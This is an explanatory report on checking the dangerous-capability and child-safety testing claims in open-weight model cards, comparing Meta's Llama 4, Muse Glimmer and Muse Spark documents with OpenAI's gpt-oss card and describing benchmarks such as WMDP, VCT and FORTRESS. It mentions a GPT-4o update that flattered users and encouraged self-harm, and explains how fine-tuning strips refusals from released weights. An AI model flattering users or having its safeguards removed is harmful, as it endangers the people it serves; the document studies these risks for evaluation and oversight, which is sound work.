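# Verifying pre-release CBRNE, child-safety and cyber-offence testing claims in open-weight model cards

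## Model cards and the three things a safety claim can assert

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its training, intended uses, test results and limits. Many cards for large language models now briefly state that, before release, the developer tested the model for the help it could give with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons, for child-safety risk, or for the ability to carry out cyber-attacks on its own. These statements matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer cannot recall a model after release.

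### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights file and a large enough computer can run the complete model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion parameters in a 60.8-gibibyte file and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, while the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

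Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. An outsider can therefore run the model at will but cannot see how the developer made it or what the developer did with it before publication.

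*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show why publishing a model's weights is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which stops many casual users, but copies on other sites and private disks remain, and a corrected version helps only users who choose to install it.

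A hosted service also has protections outside the model. The company can filter prompts and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, and close accounts. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that, after people used Anthropic's hosted model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse. With open weights, the user owns the hardware and the developer has no account to ban. Several developers publish a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on.

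The model's trained habit of refusing remains in the released weights, but it is fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint document of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and the open-weight developer Z.AI. It cites research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid safety training and even harmless training data accidentally weakened it. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models altered to stop refusing.

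Testing before release is therefore the last point at which an open-weight developer can act on a bad result and be sure that the action works. Some developers extend this period by releasing in stages. According to its own framework, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened a hosted version, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Public weights also let researchers compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour on their own machines, without going through a company.

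### From a two-page record to a safety document

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because commercial face-analysis systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which people discovered only after the systems were in use. The card was to be a one- or two-page record under nine headings, with test results broken down by group. The two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. None of the nine headings is specifically for dangerous capabilities, but the template does ask for the model's version and decision thresholds, which are both important to a modern safety claim. Mitchell and colleagues also wrote that developers need not reveal proprietary training techniques, so developers have chosen how much to disclose from the start.

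Hugging Face later built the model card format into its site as a text file attached to each model, but left the section on risks optional. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models there as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 376 had a safety-specific field, and 256 used at least one keyword related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk. A keyword is weak evidence of a test, since a card can mention biological weapons only to forbid their development. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections are vague, with a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but no test protocol or observed failure. How much a card disclosed depended on the model's developer and hardly at all on the model's popularity.

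Developers also publish system cards, technical reports and separate safety papers, and the names do not reliably indicate the contents. OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card "rather than a system card" because other people will build the systems around the model. A system card describes a product, including the filters and monitoring that the company operates, whereas a model card describes the weights and leaves the rest to whoever deploys them. A model card can still be long, and the one for gpt-oss runs to more than thirty pages. A reader who finds only a short page on Hugging Face may need to look for a longer report elsewhere before concluding that the developer tested nothing. Even then, the absence of reported tests is weak evidence that none were run. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families and found tests on deliberately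 altered weights reported only for gpt-oss, but they warn that "no mention" does not mean the developer did no such work.

### One sentence, three assertions

Suppose that a card contains this sentence, invented for the purpose:

> Before release we tested the model for biological-weapons uplift; it answered 38% of the questions correctly, and we conclude that it adds no significant risk.

The developer has asserted that a test took place before a certain date, that it gave a certain score, and that the score justifies a conclusion about risk. Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. If the developer ran the test a week after publishing the weights, the 38% score may be accurate, but the claim that testing took place before release is false. If the developer ran the test before release and reported the score honestly, but the questions came from a school textbook, the first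 two claims are true and the score still doesn't justify the conclusion about risk.

These claims need different evidence. Only trustworthy evidence of what happened at the time, such as a dated record or confirmation from an outside tester who took part, can show when a test was run. Rerunning the test today can't show this, because the scores would be expected to match whether the developer ran the test early, ran it late, or never ran it but guessed the score well. Rerunning the test is the natural way to check the score itself. This requires the weights, questions, marking method and settings, and outsiders already have the weights of an open-weight model.

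The conclusion about risk rests on an argument, which rerunning the tests cannot settle either. Someone has to show that the questions measure what a weapon-maker would need, that the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability (called elicitation), and that the line between acceptable and unacceptable is in the right place. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary tests, which ask a model questions and read its answers, give only a lower bound on the worst it can do. A low score shows that these testers did not get more out of the model on that occasion.

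OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss-120b divides along the same lines. The company reports that it ran tests and gives the scores. It then reports that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the testing and concluded that even a version trained to be harmful did not reach the level the company calls "High". This conclusion is the company's judgement against its own standard. Outside experts commented on the method, and OpenAI lists the recommendations it did and did not adopt, which is more than most cards include. The results are still self-reported, and Chae and colleagues concede that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably.

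### What a model can do and what it declines to do

A capability test measures what a model can do when it attempts a task, while a refusal test measures whether it declines a harmful request. The gpt-oss card covers them in separate chapters, one on disallowed content and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and the other on biology questions, laboratory troubleshooting and hacking exercises.

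Readers can easily mistake a high refusal rate for evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses 99 in 100 harmful requests may have no such capabilities, or it may have many. The distinction matters less for a hosted service, since the company controls the refusals and can back them up with filters. Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so its danger depends on its underlying capabilities. Tse and colleagues ask developers to estimate how much more dangerous capability a model has without its safeguards than with them, and they cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. If that holds, refusal scores become a poorer guide to danger as models become more capable.

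Refusals can also distort a capability test, because a model scores zero on any question it declines to answer. A strongly safety-trained model may therefore look ignorant. OpenAI dealt with this by training versions of gpt-oss-120b to be harmful and testing those, without releasing them.

Refusal tests are still useful because most people use a model as the developer released it. But a skilled team needs to alter the weights only once to remove the safeguards, and can then publish the altered model for everyone else.

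### Uplift

The invented sentence presents the model's own exam mark, 38%, as the result of an uplift test. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than the same person could without it, for instance with internet search alone. Measuring it takes two figures. If people complete 30% of a task with a search engine and 35% with a search engine and the model, the uplift is five percentage points. The invented sentence gives neither figure, because nobody tested how people performed with the model or without it.

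A related idea, marginal risk, applies the same subtraction to society. It is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The result depends heavily on what the developer subtracts. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would advance the frontier of biological capability among open models. It concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the harmfully trained gpt-oss without any such training. The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't show how much any of those models adds to a search engine. If each developer compares its model with the last release, small increases in risk can also add up to a large one, a danger that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises about marginal risk in general. Tse and colleagues add that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with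 existing tools.

### Who can obtain the test

Whether an outsider can check a score depends on who holds the questions. Anyone can download a public test. The owner of a controlled test gives it only to vetted parties, and the owner of a private test shares it with no one. Owners have decent reasons for secrecy. A good set of questions about making weapons is itself hazardous, and questions that circulate online can end up in training data and inflate later scores.

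How far a reader can check a result depends on whether the test is public, controlled or private. Anyone with the computing power can rerun a public test on the published weights. Only a few approved groups can rerun a controlled test, and everyone else has to trust them. For a private test, an outsider can at best build something similar, and if the scores disagree, the developer can reply that it was a different test. A test with public questions but an unpublished marking scheme is only partly public. It is as hard to establish when a public test was run as it is for a private one.

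### The details that fix a claim's meaning

"We tested the model" can refer to several sets of weights. Developers save successive versions, called checkpoints, during training, and the one they test may not be the one they publish. OpenAI's study of harmful training, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), used a "near-final checkpoint" of gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers describe as similar in capability to the final model. The difference is probably harmless, and they disclosed it, but rerunning the tests on the downloaded weights would not exactly repeat the study. The study also concentrated on the larger model because it was more capable, so readers have to infer how the result applies to gpt-oss-20b.

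A claim must be equally precise about the hazard. OpenAI's risk category is "Biological and Chemical", so a result in that category doesn't support conclusions about nuclear material or explosives. The more common abbreviation, "CBRN", also leaves out explosives. The claim must name the test too, because a card can label both a multiple-choice quiz and a laboratory troubleshooting exercise as biology.

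A safety claim can also state the test conditions, such as the tools, number of attempts and effort that the testers allowed the model. These can affect a score more than any other factor. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, at its lowest reasoning setting without tools, and 97.9% at its highest setting with tools, using the same weights. A hazard test may be less sensitive to these settings than a mathematics test, but if a card gives a score without them, readers can't rule out a difference that large.

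A score also needs a comparison (with search alone, with earlier models, with human experts) and a threshold, the level at which the developer's policy requires safeguards or forbids release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks, so a reader can check a result by comparing two numbers. OpenAI defines "High" as a capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, so deciding whether a score of 38% qualifies takes judgement. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model of equal ability, since more people can modify the model and nobody can watch them do it. They also report that no one has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

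## What open-weight model cards say about CBRNE, child safety and cyber-offence

Chae and colleagues' keyword count can't show what a developer tested, found or concluded. That requires reading the cards themselves, and Meta's are worth reading closely. Meta published open-weight models in April 2025 and August 2026. Between those releases, it published a long safety report on Muse Spark, the hosted model from which it made the newer open-weight one. Some tests appear in more than one of these documents, so readers can check Meta's claims against its own figures.

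### Llama 4: testing reported without results

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in two sizes, Scout (109 billion parameters in total) and Maverick (400 billion). The model card for both, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, has a section on critical risks with one paragraph each on CBRNE, child safety and cyber-attacks.

The CBRNE heading lists all five kinds of weapon, but the text beneath it names only chemical and biological ones. Meta writes that it used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to test for uplift, meaning whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors" who plan or carry out such attacks. Meta also says it did red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, for breaches of its content policies "related to this risk area". This is closer to a test of refusals, and "this risk area" is broad enough to include radiological, nuclear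 and explosive materials, so Meta may have checked whether the model declines requests about them. The paragraph does not indicate that anyone measured what the model knows about those materials.

In the paragraph, Meta says that testing took place but doesn't name a test, give a score or state a conclusion. It also doesn't say that the results were satisfactory, though a reader may infer this from the model's release.

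On child safety, Meta describes filtering the training data and then having a team of experts assess whether the model can produce harmful outputs. The findings guide further training and red teaming, and Meta extended its own benchmarks to cover multi-image and multilingual prompts. Again, Meta names no test and reports no score or conclusion. The present tense ("a team of experts assesses") fits a standing practice better than a dated event. The assessment also concerned the "post trained model", the version trained to act as an assistant. The same card accompanies the pretrained weights, which lack that training, and data filtering is the only measure in the child-safety paragraph that applies to them.

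The cyber paragraph is more detailed. Meta identified which abilities an attacker would need from a model, built challenges to test for them, and ran the challenges on Llama 4 and on "peer models". The challenges covered automating attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and automating harmful workflows. Meta concludes that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". It doesn't give the scores, the number of challenges or the names of the peer models, so outsiders can't check whether the results support the conclusion. The conclusion also covers only catastrophic outcomes, so it could be true even if Llama 4 were of real help to someone breaking into a small company's network.

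Meta also doesn't say whether it used a safety filter when it tested Llama 4 for critical risks. For common uses such as chatbots, it evaluated "systems composed of Llama models and Llama Guard 3", a separate filter model that screens prompts and answers. Those results describe the model and the filter together. The critical-risk paragraphs mention only Llama 4, so Meta may have switched the filter off for those tests.

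Meta published some chemical and biological scores for Llama 4 a year later, in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of 28 April 2026, which uses Maverick as a comparison model. These scores can't replace the results missing from the model card, because Meta doesn't connect them to any tests it ran before April 2025, but they are useful for judging the next open model.

### Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological scores

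Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Meta launched it under a permissive licence on 10 August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). The card for its compressed version, Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, rates the model "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, cyber risk, and loss of control (the danger that people can no longer oversee or stop an AI system). The card doesn't mention radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

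Meta did not think its own policy required these ratings. Its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which sets the company's risk thresholds, applies to "Frontier AI", and Meta says Glimmer falls outside that definition because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The card presents the assessment as a precaution. The Indian Express, relaying Meta's account, reports that the company evaluated Glimmer against its framework for assessing open-weight models before release. Both accounts can be true, but someone who read only the newspaper might think the voluntary check was required.

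Meta does give scores for chemical and biological risk. The table below compares them with the card's figures for Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and with the scores for Muse Spark and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta's April report. All figures are percentages. Meta doesn't state in the card whether it ran the other developers' models itself.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark | Llama 4 Maverick |
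|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology troubleshooting) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 41.2 |
| HPCT (practical work with human pathogens) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| VCT (virology laboratory problems) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 26.1 |
| WMDP Bio (multiple-choice knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| WMDP Chem (multiple-choice knowledge) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 77.1 |
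| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |

Meta concludes that Glimmer's abilities are "approximately in line with other models in its size class", and the scores support this. Among the three models of about 30 billion parameters, Glimmer comes last on MBCT, first on ProtocolQA and WMDP Bio, and in the middle on the rest. Some of the gaps are tiny. HPCT has 100 questions, so the 1.7-point gap between Glimmer and Gemma 4 is about two questions.

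Meta also writes that Glimmer shows "strictly lower capabilities than larger open-weight models". This is true of Kimi K3, the only larger model in the card's table, but not of Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, which has thirteen times as many parameters as Glimmer and does worse on five of the six tests. The two sets of scores are some months apart, but the card refers readers to the April report for the method. Meta could safely have claimed that at least one larger open-weight model does better than Glimmer on every test it ran.

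Meta infers from these comparisons that Glimmer is "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This marginal-risk argument is fair, since a would-be attacker could already download a better model, but it depends on how dangerous that model, Kimi K3, is. Kimi K3 beats Muse Spark on three of the six tests and loses on the other three, and Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. On these tests, then, Kimi K3 is about as capable as a model that Meta's policy would not have let it release without safeguards.

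The six tests don't separate high risk from moderate risk very well. Glimmer trails Muse Spark by 12.9 points on MBCT but by only 1.9 on WMDP Bio. Meta notes that frontier models have largely saturated WMDP, and that it is hard to know what score on such tests would mean a model could help someone in the real world. So it built 44 more tasks with the AI company Faculty, based on the points where a real attacker would be likely to get stuck. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta counted a model as "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers averaged at least half the marks.

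A version of Muse Spark without its usual safety training reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological ones and 12 of 13 operational ones, such as planning. An open-weight model that Meta calls only "OSS Model A" reached it on 8, 9 and 12. These results persuaded Meta to rate Muse Spark high risk. (The report's text puts the biological figure at 53%, which no whole number of tasks out of 16 can produce. A reader can catch the slip because Meta also printed the counts.)

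Meta also ran this suite on Glimmer, but here it reports only the outcome, "moderate or lower", so the result that bears most directly on the rating has no number. Meta could have printed the three counts without exposing any hazardous questions, as the April report shows. The counts would show whether Glimmer came close to OSS Model A or resembled the weaker open models in that report, two of which reached the mark on none of the chemical tasks.

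Meta also doesn't make clear which version of Glimmer it tested. It compressed the files on this page to about four bits per parameter. Meta reports that this lowers average accuracy on 15 common benchmarks by 0.2% or 1.0%, depending on the file, but not whether it ran the hazard tests before or after compression. For Muse Spark, Meta used the version without safety training wherever refusals would have distorted a result, including on WMDP and the 44 tasks, but the Glimmer card doesn't mention such a version.

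Elsewhere the newer card is vaguer than the Llama 4 card. Meta repeats the older card's account of testing for common uses almost word for word, but refers to "those safeguards" without having named any, where the older text names Llama Guard 3. The newer card's list of released files doesn't include a filter either, so anyone repeating those tests would not know which one to use.

### The inferred cyber rating

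Meta's model card for Glimmer labels the cyber rating "inferred" and reports no score on any cyber-offence test. Meta reasons that Glimmer is "broadly weaker" than Muse Spark 1.0, which it had already rated moderate or lower for cyber risk, so Glimmer should be no worse. This reasoning would not work for chemistry and biology, where Muse Spark was rated high-risk before safeguards, because a model weaker than a high-risk model can still be high-risk.

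Meta writes that it based Muse Spark's cyber rating "solely on the capabilities exhibited by Muse Spark" and presents refusals and misuse monitoring as extras. This supports the inference, which would fail if the rating depended on protections that exist only on Meta's servers. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking-competition challenges, Muse Spark succeeded in 65.4% of single attempts, against 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In private tests by the security company Irregular, Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 tasks that each tested one kind of skill, but completed none of ten scenarios that required a whole attack across several machines.

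It is harder to tell whether Glimmer is weaker than Muse Spark at hacking. Glimmer scores lower on all six chemical and biological tests, which supports the description "broadly weaker" in those subjects. But cyber skill doesn't follow general ability closely. Meta describes Muse Spark as competitive with Claude Opus 4.6 and other leading models on most measures, yet it trails Opus by almost 28 points on Cybench. Because Muse Spark is unusually weak at hacking for its general ability, a model weaker overall could still match it there.

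Meta reports that in the multi-machine scenarios, Muse Spark scouted competently and sometimes got in, but could not move on to other machines. In a test on flaws in real software, it found the faulty code but then kept revising its input by guesswork instead of using the available debugging tools. Meta built Glimmer for long chains of tool use and for recovering from failed steps. If that training worked, it improved some of the abilities whose absence kept Muse Spark's rating down. The closest evidence in the Glimmer card comes from ordinary programming tests, where Meta reports 51.7% on TerminalBench 2.1, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, and 76.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real software. The card gives no Muse Spark scores on these tests for comparison.

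Meta says it distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, which means it trained the small model on the large one's outputs, but it doesn't say which version it used. The version Meta rated was 1.0. On the day Glimmer came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Muse Spark 1.2 the company's latest foundation model, in a post that The Indian Express reproduces. If Meta distilled Glimmer from a version newer than 1.0, that version may have had more cyber skill to pass on than the one Meta rated.

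A more serious objection is that Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its April assessment because it assumed users had no access to the weights. Its definition of high risk also refers to what a deployment could contribute to an attack, and Muse Spark was deployed in Meta's own assistant, with no API for outside programmers. Anyone can download Glimmer's weights, train the model further on hacking tasks and connect it to a scaffold built for hacking. The card applies the April rating to Glimmer without discussing these differences.

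Even so, the rating is probably right. Muse Spark completed none of the ten full attacks, and a much smaller model made from it is unlikely to complete many. But this is a prediction, and Meta could easily have tested part of it with the cyber section of WMDP. Meta reports that Muse Spark scored 89.8% on that section, but for Glimmer it reports only the biology and chemistry sections. An outsider could run the cyber questions on the published weights, although a multiple-choice score would be weak evidence of whether Glimmer can carry out an attack.

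### Child safety

Muse Glimmer's card has no paragraph on child safety, although the Llama 4 card had one. Meta lists "content safety" (refusing harmful requests) among the four areas it evaluated, and this could include child safety. The card explicitly mentions minors only as possible users. Meta states that the model is not for people under 18, and that anyone who builds it into a product that minors might use must assess the risk. Glimmer accepts images but produces only text, so it can't generate abusive images itself. It could still produce abusive writing or advice, and the card gives no results for either.

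The card refers readers to the Muse Spark report for methods, but the report adds little. Meta lists child safety as one of dozens of content categories, and for each it measures the share of answers that break its policies. Meta says its assistant, Meta AI, met the launch requirements in every category Meta assessed. It also says it does not provide quantitative results, and the two categories it discusses as examples are self-harm and violent crime. Because the launch requirements are internal, readers cannot tell how strict they are.

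A Glimmer user would have learned little even from a published figure, because Meta attributes the result to both the model's training and the filters and other guardrails around its hosted assistant.

### The documents side by side

The table shows what each Meta document discloses about the hazards. "No" means that Meta discloses nothing on the point, though it may still have run a test.

| Model and hazard | Test named | Score given | Conclusion given | Outside evaluator named |
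|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4: chemical and biological | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 4: radiological, nuclear, explosive (heading only) | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 4: child safety | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 4: cyber | No | No | No plausible catastrophic risk | No |
| Muse Glimmer: chemical and biological | Yes | Yes, except on the attacker-bottleneck tasks | Moderate or lower | No |
| Muse Glimmer: radiological, nuclear, explosive (not mentioned) | No | No | No | No |
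| Muse Glimmer: child safety (not mentioned as a test area) | No | No | No | No |
| Muse Glimmer: cyber | No | No | Moderate or lower, inferred | No |
| Muse Spark: chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | As advisers and test designers, including SecureBio and Faculty |
| Muse Spark: child safety | No | No | Met launch requirements | No |
| Muse Spark: cyber | Yes | Yes | Moderate or lower | Irregular, which ran tests itself |

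Meta disclosed the most about Muse Spark, whose weights it was keeping private at the time, and the least about Llama 4, which anyone could download and test. Developers can disclose more about open-weight models, as OpenAI did by publishing scores on biology and hacking tests in its gpt-oss card.

On 15 October 2026 Meta released an 816-billion-parameter open-weight version of the previously closed Muse Spark, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta says it gave this version extra safety training because other people can modify and deploy open weights on their own, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark Open model* (2026). Meta also said the model had passed release criteria derived from its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The framework it applied in April had a different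 name.

The April report can't support that claim. Muse Spark's chemical and biological rating fell from high to moderate partly because Meta could detect persistent misuse and monitor users' long-term behaviour, and it can do neither with a downloaded copy. Refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them. The claim therefore needs new evidence, either that the released model is less capable in chemistry and biology than Muse Spark was, or that its safety training survives deliberate attempts to undo it. Without either, Meta could argue that models such as Kimi K3 already offer the same help, but "passed" would then mean that the release adds little to the existing danger. In April Meta committed to publishing additional reports if it deployed Muse Spark in substantially different contexts, and releasing the weights is plainly such a context.

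## Question sets and expert-graded tests for CBRNE knowledge

Most of the chemical and biological scores that developers publish come from a handful of tests, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how each test works. A score of 50% is well above what specialists achieve on some of these tests, while a score of 85% on another is ordinary for a model that runs on a home computer.

| Test | Makers | Items | Format and scoring | Human comparison | Measures |
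|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology and chemistry | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academic partners | 1,273 and 408 | Four options, one right | About 60% (experts, on some of the questions) | Capability |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | FutureHouse | 108 | Multiple choice, sometimes with an option to abstain | 42% (median scientist, on a harder written version) | Capability |
| VCT | SecureBio, Center for AI Safety | 279, of which 107 need no images | Several statements, all-or-nothing mark | 21.1% (experts, text-only questions) | Capability |
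| MBCT | SecureBio, Center for AI Safety | 200 | As VCT | 33% beats the median expert | Capability |
| HPCT | SecureBio, Center for AI Safety | 100 | As VCT | 31% beats the median expert | Capability |
| FORTRESS | Scale AI | 1,010, of which 500 are public | Harmful request, marked on 4–7 yes/no questions | None | Refusal |

### WMDP and its ceiling

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public measure of dangerous knowledge for researchers, because the tests that governments and large developers used were private. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because they test knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies next to it or forms one component of it, a choice made so that the set would be safe to publish. Experts removed anything they thought sensitive, two further specialists checked each biology and chemistry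 question, and lawyers helped to review the set against US export controls. The first version had 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The table gives the smaller counts that Meta reports for the version it uses.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help a weapon-maker. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. WMDP is therefore useful only for ruling out risk from low-scoring models, and it loses that use once every new model scores high.

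Models have now reached that point in biology. In 2024 Li and colleagues measured 65.5% for Zephyr-7B, an open model with only seven billion parameters, when random guessing would give 25%. That is above the expert figure of about 60%, though the experts answered only some of the questions. By April 2026 Meta was reporting between 88.4% and 90.1% for three leading models and 85.9% for Llama 4 Maverick, then a year old. From a score of 87% on WMDP biology in a model card, a reader can infer very little beyond the model being recent and competent.

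The chemistry questions leave more room for improvement, but scores depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Meta's Hugging Face card for Muse Glimmer gives Kimi K3 a score of 84.2%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the company's first open-weight model, gives Kimi K3 77% on the same public set. Reflection AI showed each model the question and a cue for the answer, then took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable, without letting it write anything. Meta had the models write out their answers. This difference probably explains most of the gap, since models like Kimi K3 do best when they can reason before answering.

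Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP, and Reflection AI concludes that it shows "limited WMDP-related capabilities". The score might well be higher if Beam could reason before answering. Reflection AI also concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge stays at the level of "general, publicly available science". WMDP is the only test of chemical knowledge in the report, and it can't support that conclusion, because its makers removed everything that wasn't fit for publication. The test therefore can't show whether a model has more dangerous knowledge.

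### What troubleshooting tests add

Laboratory work often fails, and a novice with a correct protocol may not know why. Troubleshooting tests measure whether a model can diagnose the failure. This is closer to the help an experienced colleague gives, and is harder to find in a textbook.

ProtocolQA, part of a larger public set called LAB-Bench from the research organisation FutureHouse, is the easiest of these tests. Its questions use published laboratory protocols with errors introduced by changing or omitting a step. The model reads the flawed protocol and its disappointing result, then picks the correction from a list. OpenAI uses a harder version, in which 108 of the questions are rewritten so that the model has to write its own answer. It gave that version to 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience, whose median score was 42%.

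A published ProtocolQA score can overstate a model's ability. Meta let models abstain on the multiple-choice version and scored them only on the questions they attempted. A model that answers 60 of the 108 questions and gets 48 right scores 80%, as does one that answers 100 and gets 80 right. Readers can't tell the two apart without the number of attempts, which Meta doesn't report.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety wrote three harder tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical work with viruses. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine techniques. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons, including influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. All three are controlled tests held by SecureBio.

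Reflection AI sets out the scoring rule. Each VCT or MBCT question has between four and ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. If S is the set of true statements for question i, Ŝ the set the model chose, and N the number of questions, then

Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where the bracket counts as one if the two sets match exactly and zero otherwise. A model that finds all three true statements and adds one false one gets nothing. Someone who ticks at least one box at random has one chance in 15 of being right with four statements and one in 1,023 with ten. This is why 50% on the VCT is a much stronger performance than 50% on WMDP.

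The comparisons with human experts also need care. For the MBCT and HPCT, SecureBio gave each expert only questions from their own field, while the models answered every question. This makes the models' lead more impressive as a sign of breadth, but the experts' figure comes from many small, different sets of questions. On the VCT, all-or-nothing marking lowers human scores, so an expert who scores 21% may understand far more than a fifth of the material.

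Refusals also affect the scores, because Meta removed refused questions before calculating a score, while Reflection AI counted any answer that didn't match, including a refusal, as wrong on these three tests. The difference could be large for a model that refuses often. SecureBio has labelled 87 of the 100 HPCT questions as ones a public assistant should refuse, and Meta's own assistant refused 94.3% of those when Meta posed them as written questions. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, refused none, so both scoring methods would give much the same result for models like these.

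Despite these differences, figures from separate companies can agree well. Reflection AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 59.3% on the MBCT and 60% on the HPCT, while Meta's card on Hugging Face gives 58.9% and 59.6%. On the VCT, Reflection AI reports 50.5% and Meta 48.0%. Reflection AI used the text-only questions from a July 2026 release, and Meta doesn't give the release date of its version, so the two companies may have used slightly different questions.

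### FORTRESS and the refusal tests

FORTRESS is the one test in the table that covers all five CBRNE hazards, but unlike the others, it measures whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful help. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) hired experienced red-teamers to write the prompts. Of the 500 public prompts, 180 concern CBRNE and the rest concern political violence, terrorism and crime. Each prompt is paired with a harmless one on a similar topic, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything.

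According to Scale AI's *Fortress*, experts wrote four to seven yes/no questions for each prompt, asking whether an answer contains particular kinds of useful content. Three language models judge each answer against these questions, and the majority decides. The tested model's risk score, from 0 to 100, is the share of "yes" verdicts averaged over all the prompts. FORTRESS is therefore not quite a pure test of refusal. A model that agrees to help but gets the facts wrong can earn a low risk score, because its answer contains little of what the experts were looking for.

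Since half of FORTRESS is public, an outsider can produce a score that a developer left out. Meta's card for Llama 4 gives no score on any CBRNE hazard. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Llama 4 Maverick has a risk score of 40.09, about double the 20.61 of Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, but these scores average all the subjects, so they don't show how either model handles CBRNE requests alone. Anyone can work out a CBRNE score for the public prompts by following the instructions in Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS*, part of a collection of ready-made tests. Scores on the public prompts may differ a little from those on the leaderboard, which also uses the private prompts. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.05 in Knight and colleagues' public-set results and 74.39 on the leaderboard.

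The red-teamers developed the prompts in March and April 2025, using the models of that time, so newer models may find them easier to resist. A later test, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), has 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean, again including CBRNE. It separates the effect of language from that of cultural setting. A developer who tested refusals only in English can't assume the same result in other languages.

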